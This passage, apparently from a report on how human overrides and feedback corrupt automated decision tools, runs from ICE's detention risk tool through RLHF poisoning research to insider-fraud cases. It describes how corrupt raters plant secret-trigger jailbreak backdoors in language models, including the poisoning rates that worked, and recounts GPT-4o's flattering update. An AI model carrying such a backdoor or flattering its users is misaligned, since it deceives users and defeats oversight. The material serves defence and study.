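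The method does not fully support that name. The remainder includes everything the model did not measure, such as facts in the file that would justify detaining someone with a low score. Koulish and Calvo also infer the direction of dissent from the risk level instead of counting objections for and against detention separately. And each office's caseload rose as the election approached (the correlation between workload and days remaining was −0.85), so it is hard to separate the effect of politics from that of a heavier workload.

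The paper has some evidence from a shorter period. In the weeks around the union's endorsement, staff dissented in 26% of low-risk cases on average. The endorsement came on a Monday, and dissent reached 43.5% on the Tuesday and 53.1% on the Wednesday. A slow change in workload would not produce such a jump. However, this is a single event, and the paper's regression table for the same weeks gives average dissent in low-risk cases as only 7.4%, without explaining the discrepancy. The timing suggests that the endorsement increased dissent, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

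If Koulish and Calvo are even partly right, an organisation that adjusts its tool to recent overrides may build a temporary mood into it. A revision based on data from autumn 2016 would have produced a stricter tool than one based on data from summer 2015, even if the people ICE arrested were equally dangerous in both periods.

### When the tool stopped recommending release

ICE's later changes came from policy set at the top. In February 2015 it rewrote the tool to match President Obama's new enforcement priorities. Entering the country without authorisation after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk, enough on its own to reach the new "high" threshold of 9. ICE dropped most of the older signs of flight risk, such as a history of absconding, and the tool stopped recommending bond for anyone. ICE also cut the points for ordinary traffic offences to zero. Under the new scoring,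 the tool would again have recommended releasing the man with two driving offences if he had arrived before 2014 and had no removal order.

In 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the tool's release recommendation. The tool could still recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the suddenness of this change to estimate its effect on actual decisions. Releases fell from around 10% of all decisions to around 5%.

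Hausman found that officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often after the change, so they did not cancel it out by releasing the same people as before. When officers tried to release someone the tool had recommended detaining, supervisors became more likely to overrule them. The final decision in these cases matches the tool's recommendation, so a count of overrides would miss the officer's attempt to correct the tool.

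A sudden fall is good evidence that the new setting mattered, because gradual changes in migration or staffing would not cause one. Why supervisors became stricter is less clear. They may have trusted the recommendation or been responding to a new administration that wanted more detention. Either way, one change to the tool's settings had a large effect across the country, and human review did not reverse it. Hausman studied a change that management imposed, and the result does not show how many people ICE detained because of the January 2014 thresholds.

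Adequate written reasons from supervisors could help an agency judge whether its tool or its staff were at fault. A later inspector general's report, covered in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that the reasons were often inadequate. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, ICE released 11,754 (about 3.5%) of the 339,478 people the tool had recommended for detention. Inspectors sampled 266 of those releases and found insufficient justification in 190.

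### Bias, policy or correction

Evans and Koulish argue that front-line staff captured the tool, so that it came to reflect their preferences. They think ICE should have used the scores to constrain detention decisions, but it instead adjusted the scoring to match those decisions. Koulish and Calvo similarly write that staff could "reverse engineer" the tool through dissent. The drink-driving cases fit this argument well, because some offices refused bond out of local habit and headquarters responded by reviewing the scores instead of the habit. The argument fits less well with the parts of the January 2014 change that favoured release, which a purely punitive workforce is unlikely to have wanted.

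ICE gave a different account. In its early guidance, it described the tool as a way to support its enforcement priorities and said its method followed industry standards for risk assessment. It always intended supervisors to keep their discretion, and it told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that differences in local policy would cause some supervisors to override the tool repeatedly. On this account, managers noticed a mismatch between the tool and agency policy and fixed it. Managers are entitled to do that, but a score that officials call "public-safety risk" ought to measure how dangerous someone is, and ICE's policy preferences are not evidence of that.

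Some of the overrides also corrected the tool's mistakes, most clearly in expedited removal cases. ICE acknowledged from the outset that the tool ignored relevant matters such as threats to national security, conditions in a person's home country and how long the person had lived lawfully in the United States. Evans and Koulish found an apparent coding error that treated people convicted of violating a protection order as subject to mandatory detention, though the law did not require it. HSToday reported that the inspector general judged the tool "not effective in determining which aliens to release".

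Each of these explanations probably holds for some of the overrides. For January 2014, management choice seems the best overall description, because headquarters decided which patterns to adopt and announced its reasons to the field offices. Headquarters could not have worked out which patterns deserved adoption from the overall override rate of 25%, since that figure combined legal corrections, local customs and possibly prejudice. ICE sensibly broke the figure down by cause.

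This was open dissent followed by a management decision, not a covert insider attack. Supervisors had the authority to override, the system required them to give reasons, and headquarters changed the tool deliberately. There is no evidence of bribery or deception. The drink-driving overrides were not corrupt either, because ICE accepted local policy as a reason.

The case shows that overrides can change a tool's thresholds even when nobody has shown that the overrides were right. A few bribed supervisors would have made little difference to a national override rate of 25%. They would have had more influence within a narrow category, since overrides in about 30% of drink-driving cases were enough to make headquarters review the scores for that offence. To exploit this, they would have needed to concentrate their overrides in one category and give reasons that headquarters would accept as local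 policy.

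## Corrupt feedback in model training and ways to limit it

At ICE, supervisors' decisions changed the tool only because officials at headquarters chose to adopt them. Companies that train language models routinely build people's judgements into the system, and no official considers each pattern in those judgements before it takes effect. The judgements come from paid raters who compare a model's answers, and from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

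### From one rater's choice to every user's answer

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Suppose someone asks a model whether his report is any good, and it isn't. The model writes two answers, one tactful but honest and one flattering, and a rater chooses the honest one. The company collects thousands of such choices and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If two answers to the same question score r₁ and r₂, the reward model predicts that a rater will choose the first with probability

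exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer either one is 50%. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer has a 73% probability of being preferred, and with a two-point lead, 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from where it started. Developers commonly use an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) for this further training. A shorter method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

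A rater's choice acts like an override that applies to all later users. A loan officer who approves an applicant at 188 decides one case, and the bank's rule changes only if analysts later draw on the log. A paid rater's choice, by contrast, matters only through its effect on later answers. The reward model generalises from the pairs it was trained on, so this effect extends to questions that no rater saw. Each rater therefore holds a small share of threshold authority, although her task looks like deciding single cases.

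### Experiments with corrupt raters

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated dishonest raters in this process. They used about 42,500 rated conversations published by the AI company Anthropic, and Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The corrupt ratings were meant to teach the model to refuse harmful requests as usual, but comply when a request contained a secret phrase.

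The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without corrupt ratings, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs, whether or not the phrase was present. When 0.5% of the ratings (212 conversations) were corrupt, its accuracy fell to 42.5% with the phrase present. Accuracy was still above 74% without the phrase, so a company that tested only ordinary conversations would not have noticed the corruption.

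Much of this did not carry over to the language model. Models of both sizes learned the exception only when about 5% of the ratings, or some 2,100 conversations, were corrupt. Rando and Tramèr point out that dishonest raters can mislabel only the answers they are shown, while in the final stage the reward model scores new ones. They also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest raters often disagree. When all the corrupt ratings concerned a single topic, 3% was enough, but the effect hardly spread to other topics.

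In their experiment, Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checked the ratings. In Anthropic's data, the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the answers. They suggest giving these tasks to different people, which would be a simple separation of duties.

Before RLHF, developers usually train a model on example answers. Rando and Tramèr had put corrupt data into that stage too, for simplicity, but reported that the effect did not depend on it. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, corrupted the stages separately and together, in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. With PPO, corrupt ratings alone had almost no effect, even at 5%. Corrupt example answers alone also had almost no effect by the end, because later training on honest ratings suppressed what the model had learned from them. Corrupting both stages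 worked on the larger models but not on the smallest. The two papers' findings differ on whether corrupt ratings are enough by themselves, and since the papers used different models, the question remains open.

DPO offered less protection. In the smallest model, corrupting 2% of the preference pairs was enough to produce harmful answers to every test request that contained the phrase. Corrupting 1% was enough if 0.5% of the earlier refusal examples were also corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues call this pattern the "single-attacker illusion". A company that audits its raters and its writers of example answers separately could conclude that neither group poses a threat and miss the threat they pose together.

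The platform that collects ratings may also be corrupt, as in work by Entezami and colleagues described in the survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024). The resulting model misbehaved in the targeted domain and looked satisfactory elsewhere. Checks that compare raters with one another are of little use if the platform can alter everyone's ratings.

### Ordinary users' votes, and whether number or share matters

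Companies also train models on votes from users who are not their employees. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a user who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 of them from this user. In multiple-choice tests about invented creatures, the model then chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

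The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. In most of these tests it reverted to what it would have said before the training. Even in a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them corrupt, it repeated the false claim in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 corrupt votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than replacing something it knows. They describe the results under DPO as comparable, but their figures are much lower, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

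Millions of honest votes will drown out a few bad ones, as companies have often assumed, only if the share of bad examples matters more than their number. In the financial news test, 100 corrupt votes mixed with 10,000 honest ones still produced the false answer 73% of the time. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the same pattern on a far larger scale, though not with ratings. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 corrupt documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish after a secret phrase. A hundred were not enough. The largest models saw over 20 times more clean text than the smallest, and the corrupt documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. The number of corrupt examples also mattered more than the share when the researchers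 fine-tuned existing models.

Rando and Tramèr had concluded that in RLHF the proportion of corrupt ratings matters more than their number. Training twice on data with 3% corrupt ratings had less effect than training once on data with 5%, although the model met more corrupt examples in total. But the second round only repeated the examples from the first, so this is weak evidence about what additional corrupt ratings would do. The later work varied the number directly and reached the opposite conclusion, so a company would be unwise to rely on diluting corrupt ratings with clean ones. However, none of these studies tested dilution for PPO on the scale of a commercial system.

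### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

Ratings can also make a model worse when every rater is honest. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

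People who give a thumbs-up to praise probably mean it, and OpenAI did not blame dishonest voters. Several things changed at once, so OpenAI's account does not establish how much of the problem came from the votes.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no release test measured flattery, and OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of evidence that had helped to cause the problem.

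Honest feedback may also push models apart politically over time. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates people who tend to choose the model closest to their own politics and give feedback that reflects their views. Each model adapts to the users it has attracted. In the simulation, an adjustable pull towards a shared neutral baseline works against this drift, but in practice someone would have to decide what counts as neutral.

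### Reviewing ratings and weighting raters

A company can do without raters for some tasks. For example, a program can check whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct, and Sanderson and colleagues note that training on such checks leaves no human ratings to corrupt. But somebody still has to write the program, and no program can reliably judge whether criticism of a colleague's report is tactful.

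When a company needs people's judgement, it can hold new ratings back until someone else has reviewed them. A bank could similarly keep overrides out of its scoring data until the loans have aged. The delay also holds up corrective overrides, and a thorough review costs about as much as rating everything twice. Spot checks are cheaper but easily miss a small number of corrupt ratings. If 212 of 42,500 conversations are corrupt, a reviewer who checks 1% of them at random will see about two, and two bad ratings look like ordinary disagreement. Searching for harmful content doesn't help either, because honest raters' conversations also contain the harmful requests that safety training needs.

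A company that has several ratings for each case can estimate how reliable each rater is. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that works even when nobody knows the correct answers. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority's choice, and uses these answers to estimate how often each rater errs. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the better raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

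In a simple version with two possible answers, equally likely in advance, a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one 90% rater outweighs five 60% raters. A rater who guesses at random gets a weight of zero. A rater who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so the method counts their vote as evidence for the other answer.

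The simple version assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If several corrupt raters agree, the method may treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. It can also overrate someone who is honest about most topics but corrupt about one, because a good overall record gives extra weight to their corrupt judgements too. The method cannot work on data like Anthropic's, where only one person rated each conversation.

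### Caps, medians and the removal of outliers

A cap limits any one person's influence, however reliable they seem. In the threshold example, capping the overriding operators' caseload would only slow the drift, unless some of the other operators decide independently.

Given the results on number and share, capping each person's votes at a fixed number is safer than capping them at a percentage of the total. A limit of 1% of all votes would have allowed the 100 corrupt votes among 10,000 that Hillel and colleagues tested, and it would allow more as the total grew. Neither kind of cap stops a group of people who act together, or one person with many accounts, and both restrict an honest specialist who is the only person qualified to rate answers in a rare language.

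Taking the median of several scores limits how far an extreme score can move the result. Suppose four honest raters give an answer 3, 4, 4 and 5 out of 10, and a corrupt one gives it 10. The mean rises from 4 to 5.2, while the median stays at 4. When raters choose between two answers, following the majority has a similar effect. But like thresholds, both methods can fail once most raters are corrupt, and both discard the view of a lone dissenter who is right.

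Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single rater who misreports strategically can, in the worst case, make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. One solution would be a method that gives raters no reason to misreport, but in the worst case any such method can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k raters, or a tenth with ten raters. The proof of this limit uses a theorem that a voting rule nobody can gain by manipulating must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two fixed options.

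Their own method avoids this limit by making further assumptions. It estimates how much each rater values each feature on a known list, then takes the median for each feature. If the developer can adjust the model's behaviour on every feature independently, and each rater has judged a wide enough range of examples, raters have little to gain from misreporting. The result approaches the best possible one as raters and ratings increase. Real answers don't come with a complete list of features, so the guarantee does not transfer directly to commercial models.

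When only one person has rated each pair, a developer can look for suspicious ratings instead. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2024) treats corrupt ratings as outliers and allows for a few large errors when fitting the reward model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) removes the K preference pairs with the greatest impact on training, or gives them less weight. Its guarantees hold for up to K reversed ratings, so the developer has to guess how many there are. The guarantees account for the bias caused by removing honest pairs, but those pairs may include the corrections the model most needs.

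Raters may also adapt to whichever rule the company chooses for combining their answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes raters as strategic once they understand that rule.

### What an anchor sample buys and costs

The methods above mostly compare raters with one another or with the model. An anchor sample allows a comparison with answers that someone has established independently. In the threshold example, suppose that 10% of cases still go to operators who flag from 50, but independent experts now settle 40% of cases without seeing the recommendation, and correctly flag from 60. Operators who accept the recommendation handle the remaining half. Using the drift formula's logic, the threshold settles at

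(0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 60) / 0.5 = 58

Without the experts, the threshold would end up at 50. The anchor therefore prevents eight of the ten points of drift. The other two remain because the analysts still count the corrupt decisions alongside the correct ones. The anchor has no effect in the first quarter, when the threshold falls to 59 with or without it, because the experts agree with the system at the start and pull the threshold back only once it has moved.

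| Share of cases settled independently | Where the threshold settles |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 2.5% | 52 |
| 10% | 55 |
| 40% | 58 |
| 90% | 59 |

Having experts settle the first 10% of cases independently removes half the drift, but getting within one point of the correct threshold would require them to settle every case that the corrupt operators don't handle. A cap would close the gap with less expert work. If it reduced the corrupt operators' share from 10% to 2%, and experts still settled 40% of cases independently, the threshold would stay at about 59.5.

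Analysts could instead set the threshold from the anchor sample alone. A random sample of 2,400 cases would estimate the share to flag with a standard error of one percentage point, or one point on this scale. An organisation that handles 100,000 cases a quarter would then settle 2.4% of them independently instead of 40%. It would lose any useful corrections that operators made outside the sample, and would know little about rare kinds of case. A category with 1% of cases would supply only 24 of the 2,400, and its standard error would be ten points.

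The sample also needs to contain cases that the current system would not have selected. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (Liu, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers at the image-sharing site ran into this problem when they tried to improve the model that ranked its recommendations. A new model trained on the latest data could not beat the one already in use. Users could react only to images they had seen, and the current model decided which ones ranked highly. Pinterest therefore showed randomly chosen candidates in random order for a small percentage of requests. Users got worse results on those requests, so the company limited how many each person received. Models trained on data from these requests performed better than models trained on the biased data.

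Random selection removes the old model's influence but not a corrupt rater's, because the rater can vote on random images too. Labelling where data came from has a similar limit. Taori and Hashimoto mention that researchers at Google watermarked the output of a translation system because they worried the system would train on its own translations. An organisation could likewise mark the recommendations that operators accepted and leave them out when it updates the threshold. In the example, this would move the threshold to 58 at once, or straight to 50 without the experts.

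The people who set the answers in an anchor sample gain considerable power over the threshold. If the experts in the example wrongly started flagging at 55, the threshold would settle at 54, even though they were supposed to protect it. The organisation therefore needs to check their work as well.

Answers that depend on people's standards can also go out of date. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) analyses votes comparing pairs of language models that stayed the same over time. The share of votes that called both answers bad rose by about 1.5 percentage points a month in English and about 2.4 in Chinese. The voters may have changed as well as their standards, but in either case, year-old ratings may be a poor guide to what people would say now. An organisation that keeps refreshing its anchor will have to distinguish a real change in standards from the drift it wanted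 to prevent.

### Testing before release and rolling back

A company can also use an anchor sample as a release test, running each new version on it and blocking any that does worse. This works well for catching broad drift. If the threshold has slipped from 60 to 58, for example, the system wrongly flags about 2% of all cases, or 48 in a sample of 2,400. The test should compare each version with the established answers, not just with the previous version, because the drift from one quarter to the next may be too small to notice.

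A release test covers only the behaviour its cases bring out. The corrupted reward models in Rando and Tramèr's experiment were as accurate as the clean one on ordinary test conversations, so adding thousands more of them would not have revealed the problem. OpenAI's evaluations missed the flattery because none of them measured it. The company has since said that it will add such tests and treat behavioural problems as grounds to block a launch. The expert testers' unease was a useful warning, but it gave no clear standard for deciding when to stop.

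If a bad version is released anyway, the company can return to an earlier one. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours. The fault was easy to notice, and the company had replaced the earlier version only days before. When a threshold has moved by a point or less each quarter, there may be no obvious version to return to, and going back several years would also discard the corrections honest operators made in the meantime.

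Further training on clean data is a less predictable remedy. Souly and colleagues found that it weakened the hidden behaviour only slowly. In experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, training on honest ratings almost entirely suppressed what a model had learned from corrupt example answers. After an honest DPO stage, corrupt ratings in a later PPO stage did not bring it back. Neither a rollback nor further training removes the bad ratings from the company's files, so the next round of training may bring the same behaviour back unless the company has recorded who supplied each rating and can remove the corrupt ones.

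## What insider-threat research says about trusted staff

A company must know whose decisions to distrust before it can remove corrupt ratings from its files or corrupt overrides from its log. For decades, researchers have studied dishonest and careless staff in banks, government agencies, armies and nuclear plants. Most of their cases don't involve AI, but they concern people who did harm with access their employers gave them.

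### Malicious, careless and compromised insiders

Security specialists commonly divide insiders into malicious, careless and compromised. A malicious operator takes a bribe to approve a loan, while a careless one approves it without opening the file. A compromised operator unintentionally serves someone else's purpose, because a fraudster has forged the applicant's records or stolen the operator's password. Some corrupt overrides do not fit these categories well. An operator who approves a loan under threat knows what she is doing but has not freely chosen it, and a biased operator may believe he treats everyone fairly.

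Surveys suggest that most insider incidents involve no malice. TechTarget's *Agentic AI's role in amplifying and creating insider risks* quotes a report by the research firm Ponemon Institute that attributes 53% of incidents to negligence or error, 20% to compromised or manipulated users and 27% to malicious users. In another survey, by Cybersecurity Insiders, 90% of organisations had experienced an insider incident in the past year. TechTarget names no sponsor for either survey, which is a drawback because companies that sell monitoring software often pay for such research and benefit from alarming results.

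SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) cites another survey, also without naming its source, in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders within 18 months. This figure is lower than the one in the Cybersecurity Insiders survey despite the longer period, probably because it counts only data loss. Many of these incidents are mundane, such as an email sent to the wrong address, so the percentages can't show what share of bad overrides comes from bribery.

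Official advice covers both deliberate and accidental harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) first issued its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* in 2020 and published a revision on 9 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, CISA advises organisations to identify their most valuable assets, assess the risk from individual insiders, work with people who may be moving towards harmful behaviour, and control and track access. A lender following this advice would have good reason to count its cut-off and override log among its most valuable assets.

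Infosecurity Magazine reports that the revision's new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, but not AI's wider role in insider incidents. This material would help an operator who receives a convincing forgery, but it is the general advice on access that covers an operator who takes money to overrule a model.

### Staff who cleared flags for money

Some of the closest parallels to a bribed override come from Michigan's unemployment agency, where examiners check whether benefit claims are legitimate. Prosecutors said that one examiner, Timeka Johnson, used her access to override fraud-prevention systems, close investigative triggers, upload false documents and certify illegitimate claims. The scheme took more than $250,000, according to Right Now Oregon's *Former Michigan Unemployment Agency Employee, Partner Sentenced in $250,000 Fraud Scheme* (2025). Johnson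 pleaded guilty to identity theft and conspiracy and received a 42-month prison sentence. The false documents are the most worrying detail, because a colleague who opened one of her files might have found evidence that supported her decision.

Brandi Hawkins, a contract worker who reviewed claims for the same agency, cleared far more of them. Between April and June 2020, outsiders entered false claims daily, many in stolen names, and called or texted her about them. The IRS's *State contractor sentenced in $3 million unemployment fraud scheme* reports that she took bribes to release payment on more than 700 claims, at least fifty a week. The agency paid out about $3.8 million. Investigators seized $200,000 in cash when they searched her property, according to Bridge Michigan, and a judge sentenced her to 58 months in prison, according to Insurance Journal (2021). The agency had at least one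 other corrupt examiner at the time. Lengel's *Ex-State Worker Gets 41 Months for Taking Bribes* (2025) reports that Danielle Moore took bribes to process over $1.5 million in fraudulent claims.

Reports of these cases are clearer about the money than about what first raised suspicion. They also don't make clear whether fixed rules or a trained model flagged the claims. The type of system mattered little to the bribers, who needed only someone with the authority to clear a flag.

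In another case the automated check was certainly a fixed rule. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) describes a credit card company whose software stopped corporate accounts from earning reward points. A lead software developer secretly got round the rule and collected points on other companies' spending. He had turned them into $300,000 by the time internal fraud investigators caught him. He had no authority to make exceptions, so he had to break into a colleague's account, whereas Johnson and Hawkins could use their own.

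Amazon staff also sold exceptions. In an indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice described bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, who helped reinstate merchants and products the company had suspended. Rohit Kadimisetty, one of the people who arranged the bribes, had worked for Amazon and recruited staff in India, according to the IRS. He pleaded guilty and received ten months in prison. EcommerceBytes' *More Details about Consultant's Role in Amazon Bribery Scheme* puts the price of reinstating one seller at $6,000.

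Next TV's *DOJ* reports that the defendants paid bribes totalling over $100,000 for an advantage that the Justice Department valued at more than $100 million. That estimate covers every favour they bought, not only reinstatements, but it suggests that an insider may charge very little compared with what a decision is worth. Amazon's staff may have ordered some of the suspensions, so some reinstatements may not have overridden an automated decision.

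A bribed insider can also change a recommendation without overriding it, by altering the data behind it. In 1996, two credit union employees who updated credit reports as part of their job began altering them for money, causing losses of more than $215,000, according to CU Times' *Greed Most Common Reason for Insider Crimes in Financial Services* (2004). If a scoring model relied on such a report, it would recommend approval without an override, so there would be no entry in the override log.

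### Pressure, opportunity and rationalisation

Donald Cressey, a criminologist who interviewed imprisoned bank embezzlers, published one of the most famous explanations of fraud in the early 1950s. His "fraud triangle" holds that fraud requires pressure, opportunity and rationalisation. Pressure is often a debt or other financial problem that the person feels unable to share. Opportunity is the ability to commit the fraud, and rationalisation is the story that lets someone do it and still think of themselves as decent.

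Suppose a loan operator has gambling debts that his family doesn't know about, and a broker offers to pay him for approvals. The debts are the pressure. His opportunity is his authority to override the model, together with a reason field that he fills in himself. He can rationalise the fraud more easily than an accountant who pays wages to an invented employee, because he can tell himself that the model is often wrong, that the applicant will probably repay, and that the bank employs him to make exceptions.

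Cummings and colleagues point out that organisations have more control over opportunity than over pressure or rationalisation. But a lender can't remove the opportunity entirely, because an operator who could never override the recommendation would not be overseeing anything.

Cressey's evidence came from people in prison, so it can't show how many employees faced the same pressures and stayed honest. Some people commit fraud purely out of greed. Critics also consider the triangle better suited to theft by employees than to corruption by senior managers.

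The triangle also barely covers the person who pays the bribe. Cummings and colleagues include outsiders in their model of fraud by junior staff. These outsiders profit from the crime, so they want more of it, and because they know what the insider has done, the insider may feel unable to stop. An operator who approves one application as a favour to a broker could find the second request much harder to refuse.

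### Fraud, sabotage and theft

The CERT Insider Threat Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has collected more than 700 insider cases. Its researchers distinguish between fraud, sabotage and the theft of information because the people involved tend to differ in their motives and behaviour.

| Pattern | Usual motive | What an operator might do |
|---|---|---|
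| Fraud | Money | Approve weak applications for a fee |
| Sabotage | Revenge after a dispute, demotion or dismissal | Make bad decisions on purpose to cause losses |
| Theft of information | Payment, or a job with a competitor | Tell a broker how the score works |

Most of this report's examples of corrupt overrides resemble fraud, which usually involves people in ordinary jobs using their normal access. For sabotage, *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a CERT study in which 92% of cases followed a bad event at work, and well over half of the saboteurs already had a reputation for being disgruntled. By contrast, in an earlier CERT study of 23 incidents in banking and finance, managers had identified only 17% of the perpetrators as disgruntled. Watching for disgruntled staff therefore makes more sense as a defence against sabotage than against fraud.

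The patterns can overlap. In the Amazon scheme, one consultant paid an employee $18,650 in 33 payments for confidential information about sellers, while other insiders were reinstating accounts. An operator who sells approvals could also sell knowledge of the cut-off, which would help applicants adjust their figures to pass without an override.

### The critical path to an insider offence

Eric Shaw, a psychologist, and Laura Sellers describe how a trusted employee changes over time, which the triangle's list of conditions doesn't explain. Their "critical path" begins with predispositions, such as a history of breaking rules. Stressors follow, such as debt or a lost promotion, and then behaviour that worries colleagues. In the last step, the organisation ignores the behaviour or handles it in a way that makes the person angrier.

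An operator might have a record of minor breaches at an earlier job. After a divorce, he falls into debt. He starts asking to handle one broker's applications and refuses to take holidays. His manager notices but says nothing, because he clears his queue faster than anyone else. At each stage, somebody could help him or check his work before he accepts a bribe.

Some evidence supports parts of the path. Cummings and colleagues cite a review of research on personality at work, which found that people low in conscientiousness and agreeableness were more likely to break workplace rules. But in the fraud cases they studied, the researchers found no common event, such as a divorce, bankruptcy or change of duties, immediately before the crime. Individual offenders had personal or financial troubles, but these did not predict when, or whether, a fraud would start. The path seems more useful for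 guiding intervention than for predicting who will take bribes.

### The 2012 study of fraud in US financial services

Cummings and colleagues examined 67 frauds by insiders and 13 by outsiders, using case files from the US Secret Service, which investigates financial crimes. All the frauds dated from 2005 or later, and most were against banks and other financial firms. The researchers chose insider cases in which someone had used information technology, the evidence of guilt was strong and the file contained enough detail. They excluded cases in which bank tellers just took cash from a drawer. Almost all the chosen cases had ended in conviction.

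Few of the insiders needed technical skill. Of all 80 cases, 57 involved authorised access or a non-technical way around a procedure. In the 47 insider cases with available dates, the insiders had worked for their employer for an average of more than five years before the fraud began, so for many of them a background check at hiring would have come years too early. The fraud then went undetected for an average of almost 32 months.

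The study's best-known finding is that "low and slow" frauds did more damage. Frauds lasting 32 months or longer cost an average of about $479,000, compared with $382,750 for shorter ones. The longer crimes consisted of 58 thefts on average, fewer than two a month, excluding one extreme case with 756 separate frauds.

A few corrupt overrides a month would fit this pattern closely. Suppose an operator reviews 400 applications below the cut-off each month and approves 60 of them for good reasons. If he adds two approvals for a broker, his low-side override rate rises from 15% to 15.5%. Nobody is likely to notice such a small change in a monthly report. After 32 months he has made 64 corrupt approvals. If each costs the bank $7,500, the total loss is $480,000, almost exactly the average for the longer frauds.

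The slogan overstates the finding. The study gives good reason to worry about slow frauds, but it doesn't justify ignoring fast ones. Cummings and colleagues warn that their data show no definitive correlation between how long a fraud lasts and how much it costs. The average loss from the longer frauds is only 25% higher, even though those insiders had much more time to steal. Neither average includes one $28 million case, which is large enough to decide the comparison if added to either group. Within three months, Hawkins's fraud caused a loss about eight times the average for the longer frauds.

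Seniority also mattered. Frauds by managers lasted 33 months on average, compared with 18 for other staff, and the median loss was $200,106, compared with $112,188. Among junior staff, accountants evaded detection for 41 months on average and customer service workers for 10. Cummings and colleagues suggest that customer service work may be easier to audit, while accountants were often the first and last line of defence. An operator whose override is final, and whose reasons nobody reads, is in a position more like the accountant's than the customer service worker's.

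Trust can also make detection less likely. In what the researchers call the "insider trust trap", an organisation relaxes its checks on a long-serving manager because it trusts him. It then sees less evidence of fraud, which seems to confirm that he deserved the trust. The same could happen with an operator whose overrides have looked sound for years, if his employer responds by reviewing them less often.

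Most of the insiders appear to have acted without a partner at work. Thirteen of the 67 cases involved collusion, and in twelve of those the partners included someone outside the organisation. The researchers did not know whether another 14 cases involved collusion. The known cases favour separation of duties, since an insider who needed a second employee would have had to recruit one, although a broker who can bribe one operator may be able to bribe two.

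### What managers get wrong

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected failures from fields as different as banking and the protection of political leaders. They chose cases to illustrate mistakes, so their work does not show how common each mistake is. Organisations could easily repeat several of these mistakes with operators who review AI decisions.

One mistake is to assume that carefully screened staff are safe. Before two of her own bodyguards assassinated Indira Gandhi in 1984, the officer in charge of her security had concentrated on preventing an attack from outside. Staff who were trustworthy when they were screened can also be coerced later. In 2004, the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together, but thieves took both managers' families hostage and stole £26 million. An operator who passed every check could be threatened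 in the same way.

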